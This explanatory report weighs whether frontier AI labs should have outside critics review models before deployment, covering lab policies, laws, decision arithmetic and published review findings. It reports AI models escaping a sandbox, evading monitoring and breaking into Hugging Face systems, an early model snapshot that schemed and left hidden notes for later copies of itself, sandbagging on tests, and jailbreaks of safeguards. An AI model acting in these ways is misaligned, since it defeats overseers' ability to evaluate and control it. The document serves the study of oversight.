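# Should a frontier AI lab consult outside critics before it deploys a model? What it may learn and what the delay costs

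## What is being decided, and who are the outside critics?

A frontier lab is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models in the world. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Before such a company deploys a new model, its own staff test whether the model could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network, whether it deceives the people who run it, and whether the safeguards around it hold. If the results look acceptable, the executives can deploy the model or first ask people outside the company to look for problems the staff missed. The outsiders may find a serious flaw, or they may find nothing after the company has lost weeks, shared confidential information and let a rival get ahead.

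An outside critic is anyone who does not work for the lab but whom the lab asks to find fault with its model, safety argument or plan. Some are independent evaluators, such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, which test models or review a lab's safety evidence. Others are individual researchers, or people who think the lab is wrong about something broader than any one model.

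Labs already consult outsiders before release. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), the evaluator usually tests a version of the model through an API, a remote connection of the kind that customers' programs use. This shows how the model behaves when an outsider gives it tasks, but it shows much less about what the model can do inside the company that built it. That gap mattered in July 2026, when OpenAI models undergoing internal testing escaped their sandbox (a sealed computing environment), evaded the company's monitoring and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others.

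### From training to release

"Deployment" means putting a model to use, and the first users are sometimes the lab's own employees. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post of 18 November, sets out three stages. In the research stage, the company trains and tests the model in sandboxes with no live internet access, because it cannot yet rely on the model to behave well. In internal deployment, employees use the model for practical work. External deployment, or release, makes it available to people and organisations more broadly. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next, so its executives have to decide at least twice whether to consult outside critics.

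The earlier of those two moments is easy to overlook. Labs use their strongest models to write code, run experiments and train, evaluate and monitor other models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, identifies this internal use as the most likely near-term setting for sabotage by a misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues aims its developers did not intend. A system that does much of a lab's work has the opportunity to interfere with the training of its successors and with the evidence the lab uses to judge whether they are safe.

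Yet the labs' rules are strictest for release. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company assesses a new frontier model for dangerous capabilities before first deploying it externally. It may skip the assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a small number of trusted testers. If a model could seriously help someone who misuses it, the company must judge the safeguards on its use adequate before deploying it externally, but not before deploying it internally. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, the company must also judge the safeguards adequate before any "high-risk internal deployment".

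Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that explains how dangerous its models are and why it thinks the benefits justify the danger. Between reports, it must publish an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than any it has publicly analysed. Staff may therefore be using the model before anyone outside can read about it. An evaluator who arrives "before deployment", in the everyday sense of before release, may arrive well after the model was first deployed internally.

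### Who decides

At OpenAI the advice comes from the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of internal leaders from different parts of the company. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, this group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees what the leadership does. OpenAI (2025) stated in an update on its voluntary commitments that the committee can delay a release while safety concerns remain open. Under the looser wording of November 2026, the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee, so it is unclear which decisions must go to them.

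The staff under these bodies have changed too. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups. The entry is an AI-generated summary of press coverage, so it is weak evidence about how well those groups now do the work.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee responsible for carrying out its scaling policy, make the final decisions on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the resulting deployments. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, normally learn of the decision afterwards. But both must explicitly approve the Risk Report if what the company calls marginal risk analysis plays a major part in the decision to go ahead. This is the argument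 that its own models add relatively little to dangers that other developers' models already create.

Google DeepMind divides oversight of model releases among several bodies. Google (2026) identifies a Launch Review forum that approves releases, and an AGI Futures Council made up of senior managers and board members of Alphabet, Google's parent company. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work.) Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* adds a Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviews projects against the company's AI principles and advises the teams, and an AGI Safety Council led by co-founder Shane Legg. It is hard to tell which of these bodies could stop a launch that the others wanted. According to a third-party summary by ConductAtlas, a model with critical capabilities cannot go into general release until a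 corporate governance body approves a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* nonetheless calls the framework's governance section thin and its external accountability limited.

An outside evaluator has no vote in any of these arrangements and can change the decision only by convincing someone who has one or by making the findings public.

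### What a lab can ask an outsider to do

The most familiar request is to test something, often by red-teaming, which means trying to make a system fail or cause harm. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks red-teaming part of the monitoring that Anthropic applies to its own AI agents, and found previously unknown vulnerabilities. Charnock and colleagues count this as the first "embedded" assessment of a frontier lab, meaning that the evaluator has access close to an employee's. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host more. METR and Redwood Research, another outside organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI on the Hugging Face incident. These visits suggest, very roughly, that testing a finished model just before release would take from about a week to about a month, though neither visit was a test of that kind.

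A lab can also ask an outsider to review its written case for safety, and the reviewer need not run the model. A lab may have done every test correctly and still have drawn a conclusion that the tests do not support. Under Anthropic's procedure for this kind of review, the reviewer receives a Risk Report with almost nothing redacted and judges whether it contains enough information and whether its reasoning is sound. The reviewer also identifies points of disagreement and ways to reduce the risk further, assesses whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable, and publishes the results. Anthropic asks for the commentary within 30 days. It wants reviewers who understand how evaluations can mislead, for example when a model fakes good behaviour.

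A plan critic disputes the lab's strategy or its assumptions, which no test of a single model can settle. For example, Anthropic argues in its policy that if one developer paused while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. A critic might accept every test result in a Risk Report and still reject this assumption.

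Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, come close to doing so. Working at SaferAI, a research organisation, they scored the published safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Among their objections is that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards sink across the whole industry with no company feeling responsible. (All three labs have issued new framework documents since.)

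Criticism of this sort has no standard length. The SaferAI study was large, with 780 separate scores. But a lab that has already written its plan could probably get a useful objection from a well-chosen critic within days, and could ask for it long before the model exists.

The jobs can overlap. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits in which outsiders with secure access to confidential information verify a company's safety claims and judge its practices against relevant standards. These audits would extend well beyond the model to how the company makes its safety decisions. However, checking whether a company follows its plan does not establish whether the plan is good.

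### How much the labs leave to their own judgement

All three labs commit to involving outsiders, but with qualifiers. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover evaluations by its own staff and by external parties "as appropriate". OpenAI will work with third parties "when available and feasible", according to the passage of its Preparedness Framework that Charnock and colleagues quote. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, OpenAI "may solicit" input from external experts. Google DeepMind will involve external parties "where required or appropriate", and internal and external experts "as needed".

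Some of this is reasonable, since a small update to an old model does not need a month of scrutiny and qualified evaluators are scarce. Anthropic also points out that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for public review of documents like its Risk Reports, and calls its attempt an experiment. But these phrases make labs harder to hold accountable, because a lab keeps its word whether it consults three evaluators or skips outside review after judging it inappropriate.

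Anthropic has gone furthest towards a fixed trigger for external review, but it still keeps much discretion. A full review is compulsory when a Risk Report meets two conditions. First, the report must cover a "highly capable" model, which means one that could replace the company's entire research staff at competitive cost, or one that coincides with a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, probably because AI is automating the research. Second, the report must be so heavily redacted that readers of the public version could not meaningfully assess the company's conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable. When a report doesn't meet both conditions, the company will "usually" seek feedback on a draft from trusted outsiders.

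Anthropic changed the policy in April 2026 to add a check that does not depend on the executives. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can now request an external review, and the reviewers need its approval.

For now, Anthropic's external review is better suited to correcting the next decision than to informing the current one, because of when it happens. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report, then send it to the board and the Trust. The external reviewers receive it within a week of that submission and have 30 days to review it. They therefore normally review it after the executives have decided, when many of the models in the report are already on sale. Anthropic intends to work towards finishing the external review before the board and the Trust begin theirs.

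Across the wider industry, Stelling and colleagues found similarly vague language about weightier steps, including pauses in development, and they often could not tell who had the final decision or a veto. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The scores are for what companies wrote down, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents. Still, the study gives some reason to doubt that vagueness is unavoidable, because most of the firmer versions had already been written somewhere in the industry. The median governance score was 20%, but a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 75%.

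The policy texts are also changing. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version of its Preparedness Framework.

### What the law requires

Bengio, Clare and colleagues concluded in the *International AI Safety Report* (February 2026) that most risk management in the field was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were beginning to turn some practices into law. The same is true of outside review, and the rules differ on when it takes place.

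The European Union comes closest to requiring a lab to consult outside critics before it deploys a model. Its AI Act places duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, and a company can show that it complies by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Under Appendix 3.5 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter, signatories must "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". These evaluations are part of the risk assessment that a signatory carries out before it puts a model on the European market. A signatory is exempt if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none.

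OpenAI's document says "may solicit" where the Code says "ensure", which is odd because the document is the public summary of the company's framework under that Code. The exceptions may explain the difference, or the fuller version may commit the company more firmly. The public text alone doesn't show whether OpenAI regards outside evaluation as a duty.

Illinois's law SB 315 requires large frontier developers to publish their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks, whatever that approach is. From 2028, they must also hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law. Because the audits are yearly and not tied to deployments, a lab could train, deploy and replace a model between two of them. The auditor would be checking afterwards whether the company had done what it promised.

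California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that also covers internal deployment. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can face a fine of up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it remains unclear what would count as a violation. The fine gives developers some reason to keep a firm promise in the framework, but very little reason to keep one qualified by "as appropriate".

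The White House Accord of September 2026 is not binding, so it cannot require the companies that signed it to seek review before deploying a model. Of these measures, only the European Code calls for an outside evaluation before release, and none requires a lab to consult anyone who disputes its plan.

At the start of December, RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reported that OpenAI had since proposed a stricter sequence, in which leading developers should demonstrate adequate safeguards before they cross each new capability threshold. OpenAI argues that common rules would keep cautious companies from losing ground commercially. The proposal is addressed to the industry and has no legal force.

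## How can an executive weigh what might be learned against the delay?

The law leaves most of this choice to the labs, so an executive needs a way to tell whether a particular review is worth the delay. The usual tool is *value of information*, the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. A review has value in this sense only if at least one of its possible results would change what the executive does.

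Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford University, set out the theory in 1966 in a short paper that Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. Claude Shannon's existing mathematical theory measured information by probabilities alone. Howard objected that someone making a decision also needs to know what is at stake, and that on Shannon's measure, news that you have lost all your savings counts for no more than equally improbable news about your supper.

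Howard's example is a company bidding for a contract without knowing what the work will cost or what the lowest rival bid will be. The cost could be anything from 0 to 1 (in millions of dollars, say) and the rival bid anything from 0 to 2, with every value in each range equally likely. The company's best bid is 1.25, which gives an expected profit of about 0.28. Howard then worked out the most the company should pay a clairvoyant to reveal one of the unknowns. Learning its own cost would add only about 0.01 to its expected profit, while learning the rival bid would double it. The range of possible rival bids is only twice as wide as the range of possible costs, yet knowing the rival bid is worth 27 times as much, because the company can then bid just under the rival when the contract looks profitable and stay out when it doesn't.

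The best question for a lab to put to an outsider may be one whose answer could change the release, even if its staff are less sure about something else. They may have very little idea how a model will affect employment over five years, but studying that won't help with this month's release if no answer would change it. Whether a safeguard stops people from extracting instructions for a weapon is a much narrower question, but the answer could change the lab's plans the same day.

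No real test can be worth more than a clairvoyant's perfect information, so the value of that information is also an upper limit. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026), a framework for organisations choosing which uses of AI to try out, applies this limit to a live trial costing $200,000. Perfect information about the value of that application would be worth at most $88,629, so the organisation can reject the trial without assessing how good its data would be.

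### A rule for a lab that is about to release

Suppose internal tests have found nothing that would stop a release, and the executives will go ahead unless an outside review gives them a reason not to. Four outcomes are possible. If the model has a serious flaw and the reviewers find it, the lab pays to fix it and avoids the much larger loss from releasing a flawed model. If the reviewers miss the flaw, the lab releases the model as it would have without the review. If they report a serious flaw that doesn't exist, the lab spends money investigating a false alarm. If there is no serious flaw and they report none, the review only delays the release.

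So the review's value comes from the flaws it catches, less the cost of its false alarms. It is worth doing if that value exceeds the cost of the delay:

p·d·(L − F) − (1 − p)·f·A > c·t

The numbers in the right-hand column below are invented to show how the rule works.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| p | chance that a serious flaw remains after internal tests | 5% |
| d | added detection rate: chance that the outsiders find a flaw that internal tests missed | 40% |
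| L | loss if the lab releases the flaw | $2bn |
| F | cost of fixing the flaw before release | $50m |
| f | chance of a false alarm when there is no serious flaw | 5% |
| A | cost of a false alarm | $20m |
| c | delay cost per week | $10m or $50m |
| t | weeks that the review adds | to be worked out |

The chance that a flaw remains and the outsiders find it is 40% of 5%, or 2%. Finding it saves $1.95bn, so that chance is worth $39m on average. The chance of a false alarm is 5% of 95%, or 4.75%, and at $20m each, false alarms cost $0.95m on average. Consulting the outsiders is therefore worth $38.05m before counting the cost of delay. If delay costs $10m a week, the lab should accept up to 3.8 weeks. If it costs $50m a week, the limit is 0.76 weeks, a little over five days.

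In this example, the lab should investigate every alarm even though about 70% would be false, because ignoring a true alarm costs $2bn and investigating a false one costs $20m. A perfect reviewer, who caught every flaw and raised no false alarms, would be worth $97.5m. A ten-week delay at $10m a week would cost $100m, so no reviewer could justify it, however skilled.

F and A need to include any further delay while staff fix a flaw or investigate an alarm, which could easily outlast the review. The costs should also include fees, staff time and the risk of leaked secrets, as a lump sum that doesn't depend much on the number of weeks. The rule applies only to a lab that would otherwise release the model. If the executives were inclined to hold it back, the review would be valuable because a clean result might persuade them to release it.

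### Who bears the loss

L covers everyone's losses, and a lab may bear only some of them. People harmed by a model may never trace the harm to it, or may find it too expensive to sue. If the lab in the example would bear a fifth of the $2bn, the review is worth $6.05m to the lab, which justifies only about four days of delay at $10m a week. A three-week review would leave the lab $24m worse off, but society as a whole would be $8m better off if it bore the same delay cost. An executive who counts only the lab's losses could therefore do the arithmetic correctly and still skip a review that would benefit society.

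The gap widens as the possible disaster grows. If L were $20bn and the lab's own share stayed at $400m, the review would justify almost 40 weeks of delay from society's point of view, but still only four days from the lab's. Limited liability, the rule that a company's owners can lose no more than they put in, caps the lab's share in this way once the damage exceeds what the company is worth.

The lab and society also lose different amounts from a delay. The lab loses the sales that go to a rival during the delay, but the rival gains most of what the lab loses. Customers who would have benefited from the model also lose something, and their loss never appears in the lab's accounts. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

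In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, the economists Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) found that when private and social interests conflict, compulsory testing alone does not produce the best outcome for society. Testing combined with liability for harm to others came close if tests were cheap, even when developers had limited liability. In another early version of the paper, Guerreiro and colleagues concluded that taxes making developers pay for the harm they impose would be hard to apply where developers have limited liability or hold different beliefs about the risk.

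In the May 2026 version, which gives prominence to those differences in belief, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) point out that a regulator cannot observe what a developer expects to happen, and so cannot set the right tax. They propose that the regulator instead choose between immediate release and a limited trial, then use the trial's results to approve or withdraw the model. This is close to the rule above, except that the regulator, who counts the whole of L, makes the choice. Differences in belief are a second reason why a lab might review too little, since an executive who sincerely believes that p is tiny will undervalue the review even if the company would have to pay for all the damage.

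### Changing the assumptions

A skilled evaluator may still have a low added detection rate. If the outsiders run the same tests as the lab's staff, on the same version of the model and with the same access, they will mostly find what the staff already found. If d is 5% instead of 40%, the review in the example is worth less than $4m, which justifies a delay of under three days at $10m a week, and if d is zero, the review can produce only false alarms.

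Outside critics and the lab's own testers could miss some flaws for the same reason. The mathematician Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, argues that evaluations fail if a model is able and inclined to deceive its testers, for instance by pretending to be less capable than it is. A model that fools the lab's testers in this way would probably also fool outsiders who set it similar tasks. A lab would gain more from reviewers who use different methods, such as examining the training process or attacking the monitoring around the model.

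Estimating d in advance is hard, especially for a lab that has had few reviews. Someone trained in operations research made a similar point in a comment on *Value of Information*, a post on the forum LessWrong, saying that you can't predict very well what research will show before you have done any. An early review might therefore be worth more than the formula suggests, because it also gives the lab some idea of what later reviews would find.

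The delay is often easier to change. In the formula, t is the number of weeks the review adds to the schedule, which may be far fewer than the weeks it takes. If a four-week review overlaps with three and a half weeks of internal work the lab must do anyway, it adds half a week. Even at $50m a week, that delay costs $25m, less than the $38.05m the review is worth. If the lab ran the same review after the internal work, the delay would cost $200m. But when the two overlap, the outsiders may spend some of their time on a version of the model that the lab then changes, which lowers d.

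A review is no use for the release decision if the executive will release the model regardless. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* gives an example of the opposite case. One of its proposed pilots would cost $140,000 and has a calculated value of $335,104. But that value depends on a decision to expand the application to full scale, which the organisation's own risk rules forbid whatever the pilot's results. Under the framework, the $335,104 is therefore not a reason to fund the pilot. A lab that will keep to an announced launch date whatever the review finds is in the same position, except that it has already decided to go ahead.

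The review could still affect other choices. The lab might release on the planned day but restrict who gets access, add monitoring, or train its next model differently. If the reviewers publish, their findings may also change what customers or regulators do. An executive who justifies a review on these grounds should value it by what those changes are worth, and leave out the $2bn disaster, which the review would not prevent. To check whether the review could delay the release, the lab can write down beforehand which findings would lead it to do so. If nobody can name any, the review probably won't change the release date.

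### Irreversible harm

The size of L depends partly on whether the lab can undo its decision. Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied this kind of problem in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. In the simplest version, someone can develop wild land now or leave it alone. Development is permanent, but undeveloped land can still be developed later, when people know more about what the wilderness is worth. Leaving the land alone has extra value because it keeps that choice open. Economists call this quasi-option value.

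The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a forest. Preserving the forest for good is worth 320 if it turns out to be very valuable and 60 if it doesn't. Preserving it for now and converting it to farmland later is worth 140 in both cases. Someone who can wait to find out which case is true will keep a valuable forest and convert a poor one, and so gets 320 or 140. If the two cases are equally likely, waiting is worth 230 on average, while committing now to preserve the forest is worth 190. Clearing it today is therefore justified only if doing so is worth more than 230, rather than the 190 that an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would require.

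Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula. If B₀ is the later benefit without development and B₁ the later benefit with it, the value of keeping the option open is

E[max(B₀, B₁)] − max(E[B₀], E[B₁])

where E means the average over everything that might turn out to be true. The left-hand term is what you get on average by choosing after you learn the facts, and the right-hand term is the best you can do by choosing beforehand. The difference is never negative, since a person who waits can always make the choice they would have made anyway. Nor does it depend on disliking risk. (What one gives up while waiting is a separate cost, like c·t.) Fisher also showed that it is equivalent to a quantity that investment theorists had derived for a company deciding whether to build a factory now or later.

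AI releases vary greatly in how reversible they are. A lab that serves its model through an API can withdraw it. Suppose the lab in the example would notice the harm early and withdraw the model, so that the flaw cost $200m instead of $2bn. The outside review would then be worth $2.05m, or about a day and a half of delay at $10m a week. If the lab instead published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone could keep a copy and withdrawing it would achieve little, so the case for consulting critics first is much stronger. Even an API release can cause harm that withdrawing the model won't undo, for example if the model has already helped someone build a weapon.

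The formula allows only two choices, developing or preserving, but an executive may also be able to release a model partially, for example to a hundred users before a million. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) found that when development is all-or-nothing, the option value can't exceed the value of information in the whole decision, but that some of its conclusions need changing when development can happen by degrees.

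When a decision can't be reversed, waiting helps only if the lab will learn something in the meantime, and waiting can itself do permanent damage. The OECD gives the example of climate change. A government that postpones action until the science improves avoids spending money it can't recover, but the warming that happens meanwhile may be irreversible too.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) has a similar result for AI, from a mathematical model of pauses in frontier development during a period of very rapid progress. A month's pause at the start of that period reduces cumulative hazard, roughly the risk of catastrophe added up over time, by 0.117. Later pauses help less, and from about month 16 a pause does net harm. By then the existing AI system is dangerous, people remain exposed to it throughout the pause, and little risk is left for new safety knowledge to remove. Moving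 research computing into safety work during the pause makes learning 2.16 times as fast but postpones the turning point by less than a month.

These figures come from one scenario, and the paper acknowledges that later pauses could be worth more if stronger models made safety research more productive. Stopping development, which the paper considers, is also a bigger step than delaying one release, but the same mechanism applies to both. If employees keep using a flawed model while outsiders examine it, the delay doesn't reduce the risk from internal use. Meanwhile, customers may be relying on an older model with worse safeguards.

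An executive would probably do better to get a decent estimate of L than to refine the analysis of option value. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues (2002), which found that uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary estimates right, such as what the forest was worth to the rest of the world.

### When to stop testing

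A review doesn't need a fixed length. The lab can decide each week whether to continue for another, based on whether what it expects to learn in that week justifies the further delay.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each week the outsiders have a 20% chance of finding a serious flaw if one is still there, and that they raise no false alarms. With p at 5%, the first week is worth $19.5m. If they find nothing, the chance that a flaw remains drops to about 4%, so a second week is worth $15.8m. The third is worth $12.7m, the fourth $10.2m and the fifth $8.2m. If delay costs $10m a week, the lab should stop after four weeks without a finding. It shouldn't start at $50m a week unless the review can run alongside other work.

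Statisticians have studied stopping rules since the 1940s, when Abraham Wald developed a method that let inspectors of manufactured goods stop as soon as the evidence was strong enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) applies this idea to AI evaluations. Testers often put each question to a model a fixed number of times, even when the early answers have already given a clear result. Pilditch, of the UK AI Security Institute, wrote software that uses Bayesian statistics to update its estimate of the model's score as results arrive, and stops testing when the estimate is precise enough. In his experiment, that meant a range less than five percentage points wide with a 97% probability of containing the true score. The software can also stop if precision stops improving before it reaches that target.

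He tried it in nine settings, each with about 2,000 planned trials. In every setting he ran all the trials and compared the full result with the one he would have had by stopping early. Stopping early would have removed 57% to 97% of the trials and changed the score by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Any such stopping rule has difficulty with a dangerous capability that a model shows only rarely. After a long run of failures, the estimate looks very precise, and the tester may stop just before the model succeeds. Pilditch's software therefore multiplies its uncertainty by five when the success rate falls below 1%. The lowest score in the nine settings was about 5%, so none of them triggered this safeguard, and he checked it separately. The nine settings used ordinary benchmarks in mathematics, science, general knowledge and writing. They are good evidence that testers waste many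 trials on tests of that kind, but weaker evidence about tests for rare and dangerous behaviour. In one set of simulations, ranges that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time.

A more basic difference between this method and value of information is that Pilditch's software stops when the estimate is precise, whether or not the decision still depends on it. Suppose a lab will add a safeguard if a model succeeds at some dangerous task more than 20% of the time. If early results put the success rate between 40% and 60%, the estimate is imprecise, but the lab already knows it will add the safeguard, so more trials would be pointless. If the range is 18% to 22%, the estimate is precise enough to stop under a five-point rule, but the lab still doesn't know whether the rate is above 20%. An executive who cares about delay should want testers to stop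 early in the first case and continue in the second, as long as the answer matters enough to justify the delay.

Cutting 80% of the trials also doesn't shorten the delay by 80%. It saves computing, but it saves time only if everyone was waiting for the trials to finish. The method also works only if the order of the trials doesn't matter. Red-teamers change their approach based on what they have just seen, so they can't use a rule designed for repeated questions to decide when to stop.

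A lab can also reduce the burden of testing by choosing which tests to run first. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) recommends weighing what each test would reveal against the burden it imposes, and suggests starting with cheap ones such as multiple-choice questions. If a model does badly enough on these, that may be enough to rule out a serious risk, and the lab can skip the expensive tests. This works only if the model performs as well as it can. If it hides its abilities, it will do badly on the cheap tests too, and the lab will wrongly rule out the risk and skip the rest.

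### What the formula cannot settle

The most important inputs are the ones that a lab and its critics disagree about. Suppose every number in the original example stays the same except p, the chance of a serious flaw. If a week of delay costs $10m, an executive who puts p at 1% should accept at most 0.7 weeks, while a critic who puts it at 20% should want the lab to accept up to 15.5 weeks. They can agree on the method and still reach answers that differ by a factor of more than twenty, and for catastrophic risks there is no long record of similar releases to show which of them is right. Häggström says that no reliable estimates exist of the probability that releasing a new model leads to catastrophe.

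The formula can still narrow the argument. For a three-week review at $10m a week, the break-even value of p is about 4%. The executive and the critic only have to agree on whether p is above or below 4%, not on its exact value.

Another problem is that the formula ignores attitudes to risk. It treats a 5% chance of losing $2bn as no worse than a certain loss of $100m, but many people would find the gamble much worse, particularly if it could ruin the company. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* distinguishes two ways to value information for people who care about risk, by the gain in their expected satisfaction or by the most they should be willing to pay for it. The paper advises against using the gain in satisfaction to compare information across different decisions when attitudes to risk are important. So there may be no single correct figure to replace the $38.05m.

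This method is much harder to defend when the risk is extinction. Häggström considers a release with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. With eight billion people alive, the expected toll is 8,000 deaths, which seems far too many for a single product. But he says the calculation is on "shaky grounds", because it multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous loss, and decision theorists have never agreed on whether that is legitimate. The expected toll rises to ten billion, more than the number of people alive, if the calculation includes the 10¹⁶ people who would otherwise have lived in the future, an estimate he takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

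With losses that large, almost any review with some chance of finding the flaw is worth almost any delay, so under the formula the lab would never have a reason to stop reviewing. But the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Häggström discusses, argues that humanity faces other threats to its survival and that advanced AI might save us from them. Someone who accepts this could also assign an enormous loss to delay. The result would then depend on the ratio of two guesses that no one can check.

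Aaronson would accept up to a 2% risk of extinction from continued AI development, a limit he calls his "Faust parameter". Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each release separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity would be more likely than not to be extinct after 35 of them. An executive who considers one model at a time could therefore approve each release and still contribute to a total risk that nobody would accept.

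Howard also took a strict view of who may make this calculation. In a 1980 essay in the same collection, he argued that only the person at risk, or an agent that person has chosen, may ethically use methods like these to decide about a danger to life. He thought the law should stop anyone from exposing others to more than a certain level of risk without proof of insurance to cover the damages. No insurer could pay a claim after human extinction. Häggström doesn't think individual consent can work here either, since giving every person a veto would halt almost any large project. He argues that the labs need democratic consent from the whole population, and that at present they don't have it.

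## What have outside reviewers found, and did it change anything?

In the last section's example, a review was worth about $38m, mainly because the outsiders had a 40% chance of catching a serious flaw that the lab's own tests had missed. Nobody has measured that chance at a real lab. But since 2025 outside reviewers have published quite a few accounts of what they found and, less reliably, what the labs did next. They found problems in nearly everything they examined, and the labs fixed many of them. Cases where a lab held back a release because an outsider objected are much harder to find.

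### Advice against deploying a model

The closest an outside reviewer has come to a veto was in 2025, when Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to deploy an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, either internally or externally. Apollo had tested how the snapshot, a version saved before training finished, behaved when deception would help it reach a goal. It gave this advice because the snapshot schemed and deceived so often. For example, the snapshot tried to write self-spreading programs and left hidden notes for later copies of itself, though Apollo thought these efforts would probably have failed in practice. Anthropic published the advice in the model's system card, the report a lab issues on a model's tests, risks and safeguards.

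That May, Anthropic released a later version of Claude Opus 4 than the one Apollo had objected to. It said that the earlier snapshot had been far too willing to follow harmful instructions, that its own staff had noticed similar behaviour, and that more training had largely solved the problem. This doesn't show that Apollo's advice made the difference, since labs rarely release early snapshots and Anthropic says it already knew about the problem. An objection at that stage is also easy to accept, because the lab plans to keep training the model anyway.

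### Flaws that the labs fixed

Better evidence that outsiders changed something comes from two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards in 2025 under voluntary arrangements, and the companies described the results that September.

CAISI found two previously unknown security holes in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses websites and carries out tasks for its user. An attacker who combined them with a way of hijacking the agent could have taken over the computer it was working on and impersonated the user on other sites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the holes within one business day. CAISI had seen the product before launch, but it found the holes in the released version. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports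 on ways around ChatGPT Agent's and GPT-5's safeguards against biological misuse, which led to further repairs.

The institutes attacked Anthropic's classifiers, which are programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. Their findings included a universal jailbreak, a way past the safeguards that works for many different harmful requests. It disguised the exchange so that the classifiers didn't recognise it. Anthropic says it restructured the safeguards in response, because similar tricks would still have worked if it had blocked only that one.

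The labs reported that outsiders found flaws their staff had missed, and that staff then fixed them. Both companies had an interest in telling the story this way, but neither described postponing a launch because of what the institutes found.

### A review of the tests themselves

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI had METR and other outsiders review its method for estimating the worst harm the model could do. The model was open-weight, so anyone could download it and OpenAI could never take it back. The method was to fine-tune the model (train it further) to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

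The review's scope was narrow, and OpenAI didn't ask whether it should release the weights. METR explains that a recommendation counted only if it would improve the tests of dangerous capabilities, was relevant to catastrophic risk, and could be carried out in 14 business days with data that OpenAI could obtain. METR read a draft of the research paper, a description of the training data and transcripts from a trial run on an older model, then met the researchers.

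METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, falling short only on ProtocolQA, so a small error in that test could have affected whether OpenAI classed a model as a "High" risk. OpenAI corrected problems that had inflated the scores and reran all the models. It also added training data that resembled the test more closely, and stated how much money, skill and data it assumed an attacker would have.

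The published counts of what OpenAI adopted differ slightly. OpenAI counts 9 of the 17, while METR's table adds up to 8. The difference is probably one urgent recommendation that METR classes as partly addressed. OpenAI's model card also gives a total of 11 of 22, which includes recommendations from the other outside reviewers.

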